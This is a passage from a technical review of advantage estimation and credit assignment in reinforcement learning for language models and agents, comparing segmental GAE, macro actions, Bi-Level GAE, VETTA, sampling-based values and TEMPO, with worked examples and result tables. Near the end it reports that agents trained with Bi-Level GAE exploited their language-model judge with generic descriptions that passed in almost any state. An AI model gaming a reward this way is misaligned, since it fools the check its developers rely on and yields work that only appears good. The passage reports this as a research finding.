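With only three segments, applying a $\lambda$ of 0.95 per segment is nearly the same as not bootstrapping. A per-token $\lambda$ of 0.95 shrinks a reward to 0.36 of its size over 20 tokens, so for segments of that length, 0.36 per boundary is a closer equivalent. This value keeps ordinary GAE's ratio of credit to noise and removes the decay within each sentence. When sentences are scored separately, $\lambda$ across boundaries should probably be well below the usual per-token values.

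Such a low $\lambda$ makes it more important where the boundaries fall. If an improbable word in the middle of a sentence starts a new segment, the sentence's reward is multiplied by $\lambda$ before it reaches the earlier words. At 0.95 this hardly matters, but at 0.36 those words lose most of the credit. The simplest arrangement is to put a boundary directly after each reward and nowhere else.

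With exact value models, moving the rewards still makes no difference, because the segmental method only reweights the TD errors.

### Segments as single actions

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, go further and treat a group of tokens as one action, known in reinforcement learning as a macro action. By default, a group is five consecutive tokens. The rewards are the same as in ordinary RLHF, but the program adds them up within each group, averages the value model's predictions over the group, and runs GAE over groups instead of tokens. Every token in the group then receives the group's advantage.

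The stated objective clips the probability ratio of the whole group, which is the product of its token ratios. For example, five token ratios of 1.05 multiply to 1.28, which exceeds a limit of 1.2. The published code clips each token's ratio separately, which makes the policy update closer to ordinary PPO than the formula would.

The table gives average reward model scores on test prompts for Gemma models.

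| Task | Model size | PPO | Macro actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2B | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| Summaries | 7B | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| Dialogue | 2B | 1.31 | 1.55 |
| Dialogue | 7B | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Questions (WebGPT) | 2B | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Questions (WebGPT) | 7B | −0.61 | −0.56 |

Training also reached PPO's final score on summaries in about half the steps. People preferred the macro-action summaries in 74% of 50 comparisons for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one. In dialogue the figures were 52% and 56%, too close to half to show a clear preference with so few comparisons. On programming problems, where running the code determined the reward, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.5% on the first attempt, compared with 7.0% with PPO.

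These results are useful because they come from ordinary RLHF rather than mathematics. However, the gain may come from the final reward decaying less, rather than from macro actions themselves. Chai and colleagues list $\lambda=0.95$ for both methods, but with macro actions it applies once per five tokens. In a 60-token response, the final reward reaches the first group with weight 0.57, compared with 0.048 at the first token under PPO. Raising PPO's $\lambda$ to 0.99 would have much the same effect. On summaries, the reward was highest when the whole response formed one action, which removes the decay entirely. A PPO run with a larger $\lambda$ would show how much of the gain comes from grouping.

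Averaging the predictions can also credit the wrong group. Suppose the first token of a five-token group raises the true chance of success from 0.5 to 1. Exact predictions before each token are 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.9. The TD error is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the group containing that token and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the group before it, which had no influence on the change. Using the prediction at the start of each group would assign the full 0.5 to the right group. Chai and colleagues found that equal weights gave a better reward than using the last prediction or favouring later ones, but none of these options puts all the weight on the first prediction.

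### Two levels for agents

For an agent that acts in an environment, the natural segment is a turn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, trained vision-language models to play grid puzzles, navigate rooms and direct a robot arm. Their Bi-Level GAE computes advantages in two passes. The outer pass runs backwards over turns. With $V_k$ for the value prediction at the end of response $k$ and $r_k$ for the reward of that turn,

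$$\hat A_k^{\text{turn}}=r_k+\gamma_{\text{turn}}V_{k+1}-V_k+\gamma_{\text{turn}}\lambda_{\text{turn}}\hat A_{k+1}^{\text{turn}}.$$

The inner pass runs ordinary GAE over the tokens of each response, with the drift penalty as the only reward. It starts at the last token, using the turn's advantage as the initial value. If the inner $\lambda$ is 1, this works much like segmental advantage estimation with turns as segments.

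The paper gives two definitions of the last token's advantage. The text sets it equal to the turn's advantage, while the pseudocode adds the turn's advantage to the token's own TD error. Suppose the last token of the final response decides success, so that the exact value rises from 0.5 to 1 before the reward of 1 arrives. The turn's advantage is then 1 − 1 = 0, so the token would receive 0 under the text's definition and the correct 0.5 under the pseudocode's. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which reuses the method, also adds the turn's advantage to the last token's own.

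In Wang and colleagues' tests with a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned freely, adding Bi-Level GAE raised the success rate from 39% to 62% in one comparison and left it unchanged at 43% in the other. *ERA* (2025) compares three estimators on agents for household tasks (EB-ALFRED) and robot manipulation (EB-Manipulation).

| Estimator | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| GAE over tokens | 58.8% | 40.0% |
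| Bi-Level GAE | 60.4% | 42.1% |
| GAE over turns only | 65.2% | 48.3% |

The paper's text gives 43.9% for the last figure, but the five category scores average 48.3%. *ERA* attributes Bi-Level GAE's small gain to its reliance on token-level value estimates. This evidence suggests that all tokens in an agent's turn can share the same advantage without hurting performance.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, reach a different conclusion. Their value model has two outputs, one for turns and one for tokens, each with its own training targets. The advantage of token $j$ in turn $k$ is

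$$\hat A_{k,j}=\hat A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\big(\hat A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\text{mean}_j\,\hat A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}\big).$$

Subtracting the mean stops the token estimates from changing the total credit for the turn. For example, if the turn's advantage is 0.5 and its three tokens have estimates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, then at $\alpha=1$ the tokens receive 1.0, 0.2 and 0.3, which still average 0.5. Combining turn and token estimates led to higher average success on household tasks and simulated shopping than using either alone.

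The token part uses $\gamma=\lambda=1$, so all tokens in a turn share the same return, and subtracting the mean cancels it. This leaves the value model's average prediction in the response minus its prediction before the token, so the ranking of tokens depends entirely on the value model. The token part's weight $\alpha$ ranged from 0.25 to 3 across benchmarks. This flexibility may explain part of the difference from *ERA*, where mixing the two levels did worse than using turns alone.

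The value model apparently did not need to be large. Keeping only the first two of 28 layers raised success rates and cut the time spent on the value model by about 87% and 91% on the two text tasks. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines turn and token estimates, so that the tokens between two turns discount later rewards less.

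### Sampling values at the boundaries

VinePPO and Segment Policy Optimization also estimate values, but without a value model. They sample new continuations from segment boundaries and average their rewards. They then estimate a segment's advantage as the average at its end minus the average at its start, plus any reward inside the segment. Unlike a value model's errors, the errors in these averages shrink reliably as the number of samples grows.

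Sampling errors shrink slowly, however, as continuations are added. With nine continuations per boundary and a success rate of one half, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.24. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 200 continuations per boundary. The number of sampled tokens also rises with the number of boundaries. For a response with $m$ equal segments and $K$ continuations from each inner boundary, all about as long as the text they replace, the extra sampling is $K(m-1)/2$ times the length of the response.

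| Source of the value estimates | Learned value model | Extra sampling per response |
|---|---|---|
| Segmental estimation, macro actions, Bi-Level GAE | yes | none |
| Nine continuations, 10 segments | no | 40 times its length |
| Nine continuations, 100 segments | no | 450 times its length |
| Prefixes shared by existing responses | no | none |

With segment rewards, the scorer also has to rate every sentence of every continuation. For agents, the program also has to return the environment to its state at the boundary, which is easy in a grid puzzle but often impossible on a live website. Zhang warns that even for plain text, feeding a prefix back into the model does not exactly restore its state during generation and can add noise to credit estimates. One could measure this noise by repeating supposedly identical continuations.

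Tree-based methods reduce the computation needed by training on the branches as well. If responses have three equal segments and the policy samples four options at every boundary, including the start, the tree has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 segments. That is as many tokens as 28 separate responses, but it provides 64 outcomes. Outcomes that share a beginning vary less than independent ones, so these 64 provide less information about the first segment than 64 independent responses would. Tran and colleagues describe three such methods. TreePO generates text in segments and reuses the computation for shared beginnings, TreeRPO compares the alternatives at each step with one another, and TreeRL branches where the policy is uncertain.

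Tran and colleagues' own method, TEMPO, needs no extra samples. It uses the tree that several responses to one prompt already form, since some of them begin with the same tokens. The value of a beginning is the average reward of all responses that share it, and the advantage for response $i$ is

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose four responses start with "Canberra." and three of them continue with "Sydney" and earn a reward of 1, while the fourth continues with "It" and earns 0. The estimated value after "Canberra." is 0.75. GRPO gives every token an advantage of 0.58 in the correct responses and −1.73 in the wrong one. TEMPO doubles these advantages for "Sydney" and "It" and leaves the other tokens unchanged. The terms TEMPO adds along any response sum to $R_i-\text{mean}(R)$ before division by the standard deviation, so it distributes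 one extra copy of the response's GRPO advantage among the tokens where responses diverge.

Once a response shares its text with no other, its value equals its own outcome and stays the same from then on. In long responses, this often happens early. If two responses differ in a harmless synonym at token 30 and one makes an error at token 1,000, the extra blame for the error falls on the synonym.

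With Qwen3-4B, TEMPO solved 91.0% of MATH problems, compared with 87.6% for GRPO and 87.4% for PPO. On MedQA, a medical test, it scored 79.2%, compared with 76.1% for GRPO and 72.0% for PPO. Training with TEMPO took about as long as with GRPO.

### Step rewards in GRPO

GRPO can use step rewards without a value model or any tree. As Tran and colleagues explain, it normalises the step scores across a group of responses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In GRPO's original form, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones.

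Suppose one response has three sentences that score +1, −1 and +1, and another has two that each score +1. The five scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation changes a good sentence's score to 0.5 and a bad one's to −2.

| Response | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
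| +1, +1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | – |

The good first sentence of the first response receives −1 because of what follows it. PPO has the same noise at $\lambda=1$ when the value model predicts a constant.

The group mean is also a crude baseline. If late steps usually score lower than early ones, a late step's tokens receive negative advantages even when that step is better than usual for its position. The sum also still rewards length, so a third good sentence in the second response would raise its first sentence's advantage from 1.0 to 1.34.

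### Changing the rewards and the estimator together

Wang and colleagues combine rewards for each turn with bootstrapping at turn boundaries. A language model judges whether the agent correctly described the current state and predicted the next one, and each correct description or prediction earns a reward of 0.5. With these rewards and Bi-Level GAE, average performance over five tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose from 61% to 79%.

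They also tried the judge's rewards and Bi-Level GAE separately and compared success rates during training. The judge's rewards alone helped consistently. Bi-Level GAE alone brought large gains on some tasks but was unstable where intermediate rewards were rare or inaccurate. The combination was the most stable. However, the runs without Bi-Level GAE put all rewards on the trajectory's final token, so adding it changed both the placement of the rewards and the advantage estimator. A run with a reward after each turn and ordinary GAE would separate the two effects.

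Agents trained with Bi-Level GAE were also particularly prone to exploiting the judge by giving generic descriptions that passed in almost any state. A better estimator helps the policy maximise its reward even when that reward is faulty.

Chen and colleagues kept VETTA's estimator fixed and changed the rewards. Their agent solved 84.9% of Sokoban puzzles with sparse rewards and 80.7% with dense ones. Each figure is an average over three rounds of sampling from a single trained model, so the gap may reflect chance differences between training runs. The results give no evidence that denser rewards help when the estimator works at the level of turns.

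Both experiments use agents in simulated environments. Neither these papers nor the work on macro actions and segmental estimation trains a chat model on sentence-level preference scores with segments that end where sentences end.
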